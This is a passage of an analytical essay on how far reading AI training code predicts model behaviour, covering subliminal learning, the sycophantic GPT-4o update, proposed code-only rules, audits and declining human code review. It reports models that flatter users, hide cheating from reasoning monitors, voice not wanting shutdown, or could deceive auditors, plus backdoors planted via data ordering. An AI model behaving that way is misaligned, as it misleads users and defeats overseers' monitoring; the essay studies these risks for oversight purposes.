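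If they are right, emergent misalignment is weaker evidence of a deep feature of language models. But it is even harder to predict from a training recipe, because a reader would have to know which surface details of the data matter.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A reviewer who has learned from these cases might read the fine-tuning data as well as the code. In July 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues described a case in which that wouldn't help either. They told a language model, the teacher, that it loved owls and had it continue sequences of numbers. They deleted every output that contained anything other than numbers in the required format, then fine-tuned a second copy of the original model, the student, on the rest. The student named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before fine-tuning and more than 60% of the time afterwards.

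The researchers also used a teacher that had become misaligned after training on insecure code. They removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from its sequences. A student trained on the remaining numbers still gave misaligned answers to nearly 10% of open questions, while students trained on numbers from ordinary teachers hardly ever did. They called this subliminal learning.

It depended on the teacher and student starting from the same or closely matched weights. A made-up model with two weights shows why. Its output is

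w₁ × a + w₂ × b

where a number question has a = 1 and b = 1, and an animal question has a = 1 and b = 0. The student starts with the weights (1, 1). The teacher started there too, but a preference for owls has moved its first weight, so its weights are (2, 1). On the number question the teacher gives 3 and the student gives 2. A gradient step that closes this gap raises both of the student's weights by the same amount, to (1.5, 1.5). The student now answers 3 on the number question, as it should. But its answer to the animal question has risen from 1 to 1.5, halfway to the teacher's 2, although its training data contained no animal question.

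Suppose the student had started with the weights (3, 0). It would already give 3 on the number question, so it would learn nothing from the teacher, and its answer to the animal question would stay at 3. The number data pass on the teacher's preference only to a model whose weights are arranged in the same way. Reading the data more carefully wouldn't reveal the preference, because a reader couldn't decode it without the weights.

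According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), Cloud and colleagues found subliminal learning most reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, but also showed it in an open Qwen model, and another group showed it in a small Gemma model. The paper attributes the effect to LoRA, a popular fine-tuning method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. OpenAI doesn't publish how its fine-tuning service works, so outsiders can't check this explanation for the GPT models. If the explanation is right, a reviewer who saw LoRA in the training code would know that a trait might pass to the student model, but not which trait.

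### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Training can also produce surprises outside experiments designed to find them. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, agreed with their doubts and encouraged impulsive plans. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later and explained what had happened in a post in early May.

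The update combined several changes, including better use of users' memory settings and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that each change looked beneficial alone, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

A reward that adds two signals is easy to read. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the main signal scores an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings score them 0.4 and 0.9.

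| Weight of the thumbs signal | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.76 | 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.63 |
| 30% | 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.68 | 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.69 |

Training favours the honest answer at 10% and slightly favours the flattering one at 30%. To calculate this, a reviewer would need the four scores, which come from trained graders and users and are not in the code.

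OpenAI's checks before release didn't catch the problem. Its automatic tests looked good, and in a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like the new model. Some of its expert testers said the model felt slightly off. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy, and it chose to release the model.

The case is weaker evidence than the experiments, because the recipe isn't public and the only account of the causes is OpenAI's own. Researchers had known for years that people tend to reward agreement, and OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk, so a careful reader of the recipe could have predicted the direction of the change. But OpenAI's developers could read every line of the recipe and still misjudged the size of the effect.

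### Predicting a model from its size and its data

The conclusion that reading code doesn't tell people how a model will behave is too sweeping, since they can predict some things well before training starts. The clearest case is the loss. DeepMind's Chinchilla researchers trained hundreds of models and fitted a formula to the results:

loss = 1.69 + 406 / N^0.34 + 411 / D^0.28

where N is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. For the October run of nanochat, with 561 million weights and 11.2 billion tokens, this gives

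1.69 + 0.43 + 0.63 = 2.75

The formula uses natural logarithms, so dividing by 0.693 converts the result to 3.97 bits per token. At 4.8 characters per token, that is 0.83 bits per byte, close to the measured loss of 0.81. The agreement is partly luck, since DeepMind used different text and a different tokenizer, but it shows that two numbers from a launch script can give a useful estimate of the loss.

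The formula can predict average loss because the average leaves out most of what people care about. It gives the same prediction for every random seed, though two models with equal loss may disagree on more than a third of test questions. Adding 250 poisoned documents of 1,000 tokens each to the nanochat data would not have changed the predicted loss, since they would have made up only about 0.002% of the text.

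Data can also be screened for known traits. In August 2025 researchers at Anthropic and other institutions described persona vectors, directions in a model's hidden state that correspond to traits such as sycophancy, malice or a tendency to invent facts. They found each vector by comparing the model's hidden states when it was instructed to show the trait with its hidden states when it was instructed to avoid it.

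The sum that measured the unwanted direction in Qwen's weights also measures how much flattery a hidden state contains. Suppose an answer in the training data scores 2.6 and the model's own answer to the same question scores 2.0. The training answer is more flattering by 0.6, so fine-tuning on many like it should make the model more flattering. In the experiments, datasets with larger differences produced larger shifts in the trait. The method also flagged examples in real conversations that looked harmless to a reader or a language model judge.

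Emergent misalignment provides similar evidence. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) recorded a model's internal activity on test questions before any narrow fine-tuning. From these records alone, they could predict how well aligned its answers to the various questions would be afterwards. So the starting model partly determines this seemingly surprising result, which helps explain why reading the training code doesn't reveal it.

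Influence methods start from the other end, with something a finished model has said, and look for the training text behind it. The direct way would be to delete one page, train the model again and see whether the answer became less likely. With billions of pages nobody can do that, so the methods estimate the result from gradients. If a page's gradient points in nearly the same direction as the answer's, training on the page made the answer likelier. For example, the gradients (0.4, −0.1) and (0.2, −0.5) give

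0.4×0.2 + 0.1×0.5 = 0.13

which is positive, so the page supported the answer. Practical versions also correct for the way a change to one weight alters the effect of others. In 2023 Roger Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic applied such a method to models with up to 52 billion weights. When a model had said that it didn't want to be shut down, the pages with the most influence on a large model's answer included science fiction about a computer with human-like motives.

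These estimates are approximate and are more accurate for small changes to the data than for large ones. They also require the trained weights and an answer that somebody has already noticed, so they can explain a surprising answer but can't predict it.

| What people want to know | How they can find out | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| Possible tokens, longest input, computing per answer | Reading the code | The code |
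| Average loss on text like the training data | A formula fitted to other runs | The number of weights and tokens |
| Change in a trait that someone has already named | Persona vectors | The starting weights and the new data |
| Training text behind an answer | Influence methods | The finished weights, the data and the answer |
| Answers to unusual inputs, hidden triggers, traits nobody has named | Testing, with no assurance of finding them | The finished model |

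Only the top two rows need nothing beyond what a reviewer of the training code would normally have. Persona vectors might have helped OpenAI catch the problem with the GPT-4o update, since sycophancy was among the traits the researchers studied. But somebody has to think of a trait before they can build a vector for it. Anyone screening Cloud and colleagues' number sequences would first have had to think of checking for a fondness for owls.

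## What a code-only rule secures

People can learn little about how a finished model will behave by reviewing its training code, so a code-only rule can't make models predictable. It might still give a laboratory a record of every change, methods that its staff can learn from, and limits on training that a reader can check. These benefits depend on how the rule is worded and whether anyone reads the code.

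### Three versions of the rule

Under version A, AI systems doing AI research may hand over only program text. People review the text against a stated purpose before the laboratory runs it. An AI system may still try out its ideas in a closed test environment, but the weights and datasets from those trials must stay there. With this allowance, people would read three finished recipes instead of all 1,197 versions that Ning and colleagues' specialist agents tried.

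Version A still allows neural networks, because a laboratory could review a training recipe and then run it to produce the weights. But it rules out recipes that an agent rewrites while the model trains, because each change takes effect before anyone has read it. Reviewers also have to apply the rule to every part of a file, or an agent could satisfy it by pasting a network's weights into a Python program.

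Version B adds that the code may neither contain nor call a learned component. Read literally, this would ban all training, because every training program calls the network it is training. The rule therefore needs an exception for the network being trained, including any starting weights from an earlier approved run. It still bans reward models, trained classifiers that filter data, and language models that judge answers.

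Version C requires whatever the laboratory deploys to be code, without a file of weights, although neural networks may help to write it. In 2024, Segerie and Gédéon proposed a slightly looser rule, which they called Constructability, on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. They would accept some small networks at first.

| Case | Version A | Version B | Version C | What a reviewer could tell |
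|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Whether its output matches a reference within the tolerance |
| Learned optimizer | The program that trains it, but not its weights | Not allowed | Nothing left for it to train | Its inputs and any limits on its output, but not its rule |
| Direct weight edit | A script that computes the edit, but not the edited weights | Not allowed | No weights to edit | Which weights change and how, but not every effect |
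| Synthetic dataset | The program that generates it, but not the dataset | Only if no model writes or selects the text | Only as test data | The prompt or templates, and the quality of a sample |
| English instructions | Only inside a program that sends them to a model | Only as comments or a specification | Only as comments or a specification | What the author wanted, but not what a model will do |
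| Hard-coded table | Allowed if a reader can check the entries | Allowed if a reader can check the entries | Allowed if a reader can check the entries | Whether the entries are right, and whether a table serves the purpose |

Direct weight edits need the most care under version A. The direction that GPT-6 Astra subtracted from Qwen's weights is a list of 1,024 numbers, and a script that copied that list would contain a small learned component. A better script would compute the direction, for example by comparing the model's hidden states when it repeats itself with those when it doesn't. A reviewer could then check the method and rerun it.

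Version A also lets in a lot of learned material through programs that call a model. Ai2's program for rewriting maths pages would pass, although Qwen3's weights determine the rewritten text. A laboratory that adopted version A would therefore still have data pipelines that people can't fully review.

### Proposals close to version A

No law or published laboratory policy seems to require version A or version B. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) review existing laws, standards and company commitments. They know of no published scheme requiring a leading developer to show that its staff understand what they are building before work may continue.

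The European Union's AI Act comes fairly close to requiring that people understand AI systems. Developers must design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' abilities and limits, but the Act doesn't specify how well. Anthropic and OpenAI hold certificates for ISO 42001, an international standard whose auditors check a company's management processes, not its employees' understanding. In 2024 the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of scientists' meetings, called for a ban on AI systems copying or improving themselves without human approval and help. A laboratory could comply with that ban by approving code that nobody had read.

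Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits to close that gap. An auditor picks a piece of work, such as a change to a training recipe, and calls in the people responsible at short notice. In a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes, they explain what the change does, why they made it and how it can fail. They may use AI tools to find and display material, but not to produce answers. At least one of them must be able to answer each question about the design, the code and the process. They don't have to explain why the trained model behaves as it does, because researchers don't yet know.

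If the group fails, the laboratory must pause the release of every system that depends on the work until the group understands it. After repeated failures, the laboratory must also withdraw earlier releases. Unlike Version A, which tests the text, these audits test the people, so they also work for datasets and experiments.

The audits only need a sample of the work. If a quarter of a laboratory's projects would fail, 17 random audits would find at least one failure with a probability of

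1 − 0.75^17 = 99%

If one project in 20 would fail an audit, the probability that a random sample of 17 includes at least one failing project drops to 1 − 0.95^17 = 58%. Auditors would then have to pick projects that look risky, for instance because hardly anyone commented on the code. Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tried the scheme.

### A record of changes and a way back

Programmers keep code in a version-control system, which stores every change with its author, its date and usually a reason. Most teams group changes into pull requests, which colleagues can comment on before the changes take effect. If the code develops a fault, programmers can find the change that caused it by testing the version halfway through the record, then repeating the test on whichever half contains that change until only one change is left. Ten tests are enough for about 1,000 changes, because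 2^10 = 1,024.

The search is quick for a kernel because each test takes minutes. For a training recipe, each test is a training run, and if the fault makes the model only slightly worse, each version may need several runs with different seeds. The record still narrows the search, but finding one bad line could take more compute than the original training.

Reverting a code change is easy, but it doesn't repair a model that the code has already trained. OpenAI could withdraw its sycophantic GPT-4o update within days because it still had the earlier weights. A laboratory under version A would therefore have to store the weights of each release together with the exact code that produced them. If it publishes the weights, it can no longer fully withdraw the model, because other people have copies.

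The name attached to a change is also less informative when agents do the work. A member of Anthropic's staff told the programmer Simon Willison in July 2026 that the company's internal agent, Claude Tag, lands 65% of the changes from its product engineers. People can give Claude Tag a standing instruction in a chat channel, such as to fix every bug reported there. To show who is responsible, the record would need to include the instruction and the name of the person who gave it.

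### Methods that people can learn from

When an AI system writes a program, people can read its method and apply it elsewhere. For example, an engineer who reads the scheduling rule that AlphaEvolve wrote for Google learns that penalising lopsided use of a machine reduces waste, and can try the idea in a different data centre. A neural network that made the same choices would have helped only Google's own machines.

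People can learn from opaque systems too. Carter points out in *The Legibility Problem* (2026) that today's top chess grandmasters are stronger than any earlier generation because they study engines, even though engines often play in ways nobody fully understands. Segerie and Gédéon cite researchers who extracted new chess concepts from AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess-playing network, and taught them to grandmasters. But extracting those concepts took a lot of work, whereas a reader can see a short program's method directly in its code.

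Carter, a computational biologist, worries about discoveries that people can't follow at all. He argues that AI systems have no inherent reason to stick to human concepts, and he expects some loss of understanding if they are to make real breakthroughs. Doctors have similarly prescribed metformin, a diabetes drug, for decades without fully knowing how it works. Carter proposes building separate systems to explain AI findings. Version A would require the program itself to be understandable, but only if reviewers reject working code they can't follow. Efficiency can easily take priority over clarity, as when Google's engineers built AlphaEvolve's "counterintuitive" circuit into a chip.

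People also have to be able to learn from the code. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin, in which developers learned a new programming library with or without AI. Those with AI understood the library less well and were worse at reading and debugging code, and on average they weren't significantly faster. If that holds for AI researchers, relying more on AI will make them less able to learn from the methods it writes.

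### Limits that a reader can check

A reviewer can check some limits on training by reading the code, without predicting anything about the finished model. OpenAI, for example, said in September 2026 that its automated graders don't see a model's reasoning during reinforcement learning. Current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of trouble, such as a plan to cheat on a test. In 2025 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found that when training penalised such signs, their model went on cheating but stopped mentioning it in its reasoning.

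In code, the limit can be very short:

```
reasoning, answer = split(output)
score = grader(problem, answer)
```

A reviewer has to confirm that `split` puts all the reasoning on the correct side. If it looks for a marker that ends the reasoning, the reviewer should check what happens when the model omits the marker or writes it twice. A program can also check for leaks during the run by putting an unusual word into some test reasoning and raising an alarm if that word reaches the grader.

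This limit prevents the grader from rewarding reasoning that merely looks good, but it removes only the direct pressure on the reasoning. Training still changes the reasoning, towards whatever tends to come before a good answer. In nanochat's formula for reinforcement learning, the score multiplies a sum over all the tokens that the model wrote. If 900 of 1,000 tokens are reasoning, 90% of the terms in that sum concern the reasoning, even if the grader saw only the other 100 tokens. The code therefore can't guarantee that people can monitor a model through its reasoning, but OpenAI has published datasets and code for measuring how well they can do so with a finished model.

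Anthropic has accidentally broken a limit of this kind more than once. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* collects the cases from the company's own reports. (CoT stands for chain of thought, the model's written reasoning.) A technical error exposed about 8% of Claude Mythos's reasoning to the reward function. The same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 and went unnoticed for a long time. An earlier error had affected far fewer Opus 4.6 training episodes, and a miscommunication had exposed reasoning in the training of Opus 4.

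Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems, argues that Anthropic should have changed its process after the earlier Opus 4.6 error. The cases also show that a checkable limit does little if nobody checks it. Someone with access to the code could in principle have found the errors before training started. The code is private, so outsiders could not look for the errors and know about them only because Anthropic reported them.

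### Showing that weights came from the reviewed code

Suppose reviewers approve a training program after checking its limits, and the laboratory then presents a file of weights. Nothing in the file identifies the program that produced it. The laboratory might have used different code, added undisclosed data or edited the weights afterwards. To rule this out, someone has to show that the approved code produced the weights, which is hard with ordinary training.

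Rounding is one obstacle to checking a training run by repeating it. An honest rerun on different chips gives slightly different weights, so a mismatch doesn't prove cheating. An auditor would have to accept any result within a tolerance, which a dishonest trainer could exploit. Anvith Thudi and colleagues showed in 2022 that a trainer can often find different examples that change the weights in nearly the same way. A log could therefore omit a document that the trainer used and still pass. The order of the data matters too. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed in 2021 that an attacker can plant a hidden trigger in a model by reordering innocent training data.

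Training runs also include steps that aren't in the code. When Meta trained its 175-billion-weight OPT model, hardware failures led to at least 35 manual restarts in about two months. When the loss shot up, the engineers went back to an earlier copy of the weights and lowered the learning rate by hand. Meta published its logbook, which is unusual. Someone who had only the training program couldn't reproduce the run, because it depended on decisions people made along the way.

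Even with a perfect log, a full audit takes as much computing as the training. Rhyner and colleagues measured a 12% to 60% slowdown for their exact arithmetic. With that slowdown, training plus one full audit would take 2.2 to 3.2 times as much computing as an ordinary, unaudited run. With the method Gensyn used for Open-1B, it would take 10 to 14 times as much.

Auditors can save computing by rerunning only samples of the training. In proof of learning, which Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed in 2021, the trainer stores copies of the weights along the way, and the auditor reruns some of the stretches between them. Congyu Fang and colleagues showed in 2023 that dishonest trainers could exploit the auditor's tolerance for small differences between the stored and recomputed weights. Exact arithmetic prevents this because the auditor can then reject any difference.

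Sampling works better when the trainer has tampered with more of the run. A run of 21,400 steps, like the October run of nanochat, would have 214 stretches if the trainer stored the weights every 100 steps. If the trainer had tampered with ten of them, an auditor who reran 43 at random, a fifth of the total, would have about a 90% chance of catching it. If the trainer had tampered with only one, for example by making a single edit to the weights, the auditor would have to rerun about 95% of the stretches for a 95% chance of finding it.

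Dami Choi, Yonadav Shavit and David Duvenaud described a test in 2023 that takes less computation because it needs no retraining. A network does slightly better on text it has just trained on, so an auditor can check whether each stored copy of the weights does unusually well on the text listed just before it. The test gives only statistical evidence.

Cryptography could in theory let a laboratory prove that it ran the right program without revealing the data. In 2024 Kasra Abbaszadeh and colleagues produced such a proof for an image classifier with ten million weights, which took about 15 minutes per training step. At that rate, proving the 21,400 steps of the October run would take about seven months, and nanochat's network is 56 times as large as the classifier.

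For its own purposes, a laboratory can allow only reviewed code to run on its training machines and keep a record of each run. If the record is complete, its managers know where the weights came from. Regulators and customers would have to trust the laboratory's account or get access to the record.

### Whether anyone reads the code

Version A assumes that people review the code, and current evidence suggests that they review it less and less. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer asked its engineers to use AI to double, within a year, the number of changes they merged. After ten months they had nearly done so. By then AI tools had written about 90% of the changes, and there were 3.1 times as many changes as in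 early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them.

| Share of changes with | Early in the study | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |

When a reviewer approves a change without comment, the data don't show whether they read every line and found nothing to say or never opened it. But the typical reviewer kept writing about three commented reviews a month while silent approvals roughly doubled, so the extra changes probably got less attention.

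The share of changes that developers later had to undo fell slightly. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they warn that this measure misses faults nobody has noticed yet and code that will be hard to maintain. The company gave its engineers unlimited AI tools and had many new projects, so other companies may see smaller gains in output.

Anthropic has gone further with Claude Code. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Osmani, Lunt and Wang, 2026) reports that Claude writes about 90% of the product's code and that the team has moved most of the reading to machines. The team wants most changes to merge with at most one person involved, who may be the author. It tries to reduce human approvals, comments and waiting time while checking that faults don't increase. From June to September 2026, the number of merged changes more than doubled, while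 the share that the team had to undo fell by more than 40%. If the number had exactly doubled and the share had fallen by exactly 40%, the team would have undone 20% more changes in total than before.

Before a person sees a change, Claude runs the tests and other instances of Claude look for bugs and security problems. A classifier then decides how risky the change is. According to @IT's *「まだPRで疲弊してるの？」 1日3万の変更をさばくAnthropicが明かす、差し戻し40％減のコードレビュー術*, a Japanese summary of the post, changes to documentation and new features that the team can switch off need no human approval if the automated checks pass. Ordinary product changes need approval from one person, and the riskiest code needs it from two. ITPro's *Anthropic says ‘code review has become a bottleneck’* reports that Anthropic had said approving changes was "still a human call" when it offered its automated reviewer to customers in March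 2026.

The classifier is presumably a trained model too. If so, human review is only as dependable as the learned component that selects which changes people read, and a reviewer can't tell from the surrounding code which risky changes it might fail to flag.

Osmani, Lunt and Wang think that whether a person read the code is an imprecise measure of what could go wrong. They have a point about apps. A bug in Claude Code tends to annoy users within days, and the team can turn the feature off. A mistake in a training recipe may only make the model a little worse, as with misplaced weight decay, or change its behaviour in ways that nobody tests for. Counting undone changes would miss both kinds of mistake, so the evidence from Claude Code is of little use for judging whether the same process would be safe for training code.

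Review also spreads understanding of the code through the team. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports the claim that nobody on the team keeps the whole codebase in mind. One proposed change went through more than 50 rounds of review overnight. No human reviewer would do that many, but it also meant that nobody followed the discussion.

Open-source AI projects show the same trend less sharply. Bodkin and colleagues examined changes to projects from 224 organisations. Humans still reviewed about 80% of changes without visible AI use in the first half of 2026, the same as in early 2024. But comments per thousand lines had fallen to 46% of their earlier level for those changes, and to 36% for changes with visible AI use. Humans reviewed fewer than 30% of the changes from 42 accounts that merged at least 300 changes in a quarter. The researchers also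 quote Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, who writes that he barely looks "at raw code anymore".

AI reviewers reduce the review load but don't remove it. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports a survey in which 79% of developers used AI to understand changes or guide their review. Those who used AI for review still struggled with the number of changes, and interviews suggested that many had turned to AI because they were struggling. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, in which people went through 11.8% more rounds when AI had written the code.

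A company can't simply hire enough people to read every change. Anthropic's main codebase received more than 30,000 changes a day in September 2026, up from about 2,500 in May. As a rough calculation, if each had 61 lines, the median at the company that He and colleagues studied, that would be about 1.8 million lines a day. At 200 lines an hour, about 1,100 people would have to read for eight hours a day to keep up.

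But a code-only rule for AI research would cover much less than that. The parts that shape a model are short. Karpathy expects most improvements to his GPT-2 recipe to touch three files. The two attention kernels that agents wrote for Nvidia's chips total 13,800 lines, which one person could read in about 69 hours. A laboratory could require people to read recipes, graders, data programs and kernels in full, and use a faster process for its apps. It would also have to decide who determines which code people must read in full, since an ordinary-looking change to a file-handling library can alter what a model trains on.

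### The price of version B

Version B would let reviewers trace every decision before training to a written rule. If a web page was missing from the data, they could point to the line of code that removed it, rather than to a classifier's score of 2.7. But the trained model would be as opaque as before, and laboratories would lose a great deal.

Even nanochat would break the rule. A classifier selected the pages in its web text, FineWeb-Edu, after training on scores that Meta's Llama 3 gave to sample pages. Language models also wrote most of the conversations used to train nanochat to chat. Karpathy's code calls none of these models, so reviewers would have to trace the data back through two other organisations' work to find the violation.

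Olmo 3 would lose more. Ai2 would have to replace the classifiers that helped remove two thirds of its web pages, and give up most of the 57.5 billion synthetic tokens in the stage between pretraining and fine-tuning. About 20% of its reinforcement-learning prompts would have no grader, because only a language model can score an open-ended chat answer automatically. Ai2 could keep the model-written tests for its coding problems, since they are ordinary code, but people would have to read them first.

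People want assistants largely for the things that learned graders reward. In 2022 OpenAI found that people preferred answers from a model with 1.3 billion weights, trained with human examples and a reward model, to answers from GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Version B would keep part of that gain, because people could still write example answers. But it would rule out the reward model, so people would have to score answers themselves, only as fast as they can read.

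The loss would be smaller if the rule made exceptions for learned parts that people can check well. A language filter is easy to sample, for example, and code can limit a learned part to a narrow range. But the rule would no longer be simple, and someone would have to judge whether the limit in each exception is tight enough.

### The price of version C

Under version C, a laboratory couldn't deploy language models or current forms of speech recognition, image recognition and machine translation. It could still deploy software for tasks that someone can write down, such as scheduling, compiling, searching and playing games with known rules. Code is often the better choice for those tasks. On Lehmann's puzzles, for example, the Python programs that language models wrote beat the networks they wrote by hand.

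Segerie and Gédéon believe that code could cover much more. In their plan, a language model writes a system piece by piece, and each addition arrives as a pull request that people or other models review. They point to Stockfish, a chess program whose rating rose from 2748 to 3528 between versions 1 and 10 while its code stayed at about 14,000 lines. Under the rating formula, a gap of 780 points means that the later version would score

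1 / (1 + 10^(−780/400)) = 98.9%

against the earlier one. So a program can become much stronger without becoming much longer. But the example stops at version 10. In 2020 Stockfish's developers added a small neural network to judge positions because it played better, and they later removed the handwritten evaluation.

Another of their examples is Watson, the IBM system that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011 after roughly 100 person-years of work. It relied on a lot of written code, but it used trained statistical models to decide which answer to trust, so it wouldn't pass version C either.

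Segerie and Gédéon also built a prototype that recognises one class of flower in photographs. Small networks, each with fewer than 1,000 weights, detect petals, the central disk, leaves and stems, and others combine the results. The prototype was right 76% of the time on a test where guessing would score 50%. An ordinary network of about 1,000 weights scored 92%, making a third as many mistakes. Segerie and Gédéon had to sort the pieces of each picture by hand because language models did it too unreliably. Because the prototype's parts are trained networks, it shows what a hybrid can do but doesn't test version C.

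The modular design let the researchers trace an error on a particular picture to the disk detector. They could also swap in a petal detector from a different training run without retraining the rest or noticeably lowering the accuracy, which nobody could do with a few units of an ordinary network.

Segerie and Gédéon argue that a general system might fit into readable code, based on an estimate of how much a person could know. Someone who learned one new concept every minute for 20 years would learn about ten million. At ten lines of code per concept, that makes 100 million lines, about as many as they attribute to Apple's macOS. At 200 lines an hour, one reader would need 250 working years, so a few hundred people could read it all in a year. Segerie and Gédéon also want the system to have tests like those of SQLite, a widely used database with 590 lines of tests for every line of code.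 At that ratio, the system would have 59 billion lines of tests, which would take about as long to read as Olmo 3's training data.

Writing so much code is no longer the main obstacle, since Claude translated the 535,496 lines of Bun in 11 days. But that translation started from working code, and nobody has such code for recognising a face or continuing a conversation. Segerie and Gédéon say their central uncertainty is whether general, human-like ability needs something like a neural network or could come from separate parts that people can explain. Richard Sutton's 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson" argues that methods relying on massive computing keep beating those built on human knowledge. Segerie and Gédéon reply that a coding model searching through millions of programs also relies on massive computing. That is a fair reply, but no such search has yet produced a program that converses as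 well as even a small language model.

In Segerie and Gédéon's plan, the "super-coder" that writes the system would itself be an opaque neural network, which the laboratory would have to keep contained while people and other models audit its code. Every country with powerful AI would have to agree to do the same, and Segerie and Gédéon call that kind of coordination very unstable. The plan's working hypothesis is that the super-coder won't deliberately deceive its auditors. If it did, the auditors would have to find what it had hidden in 100 million lines of code.
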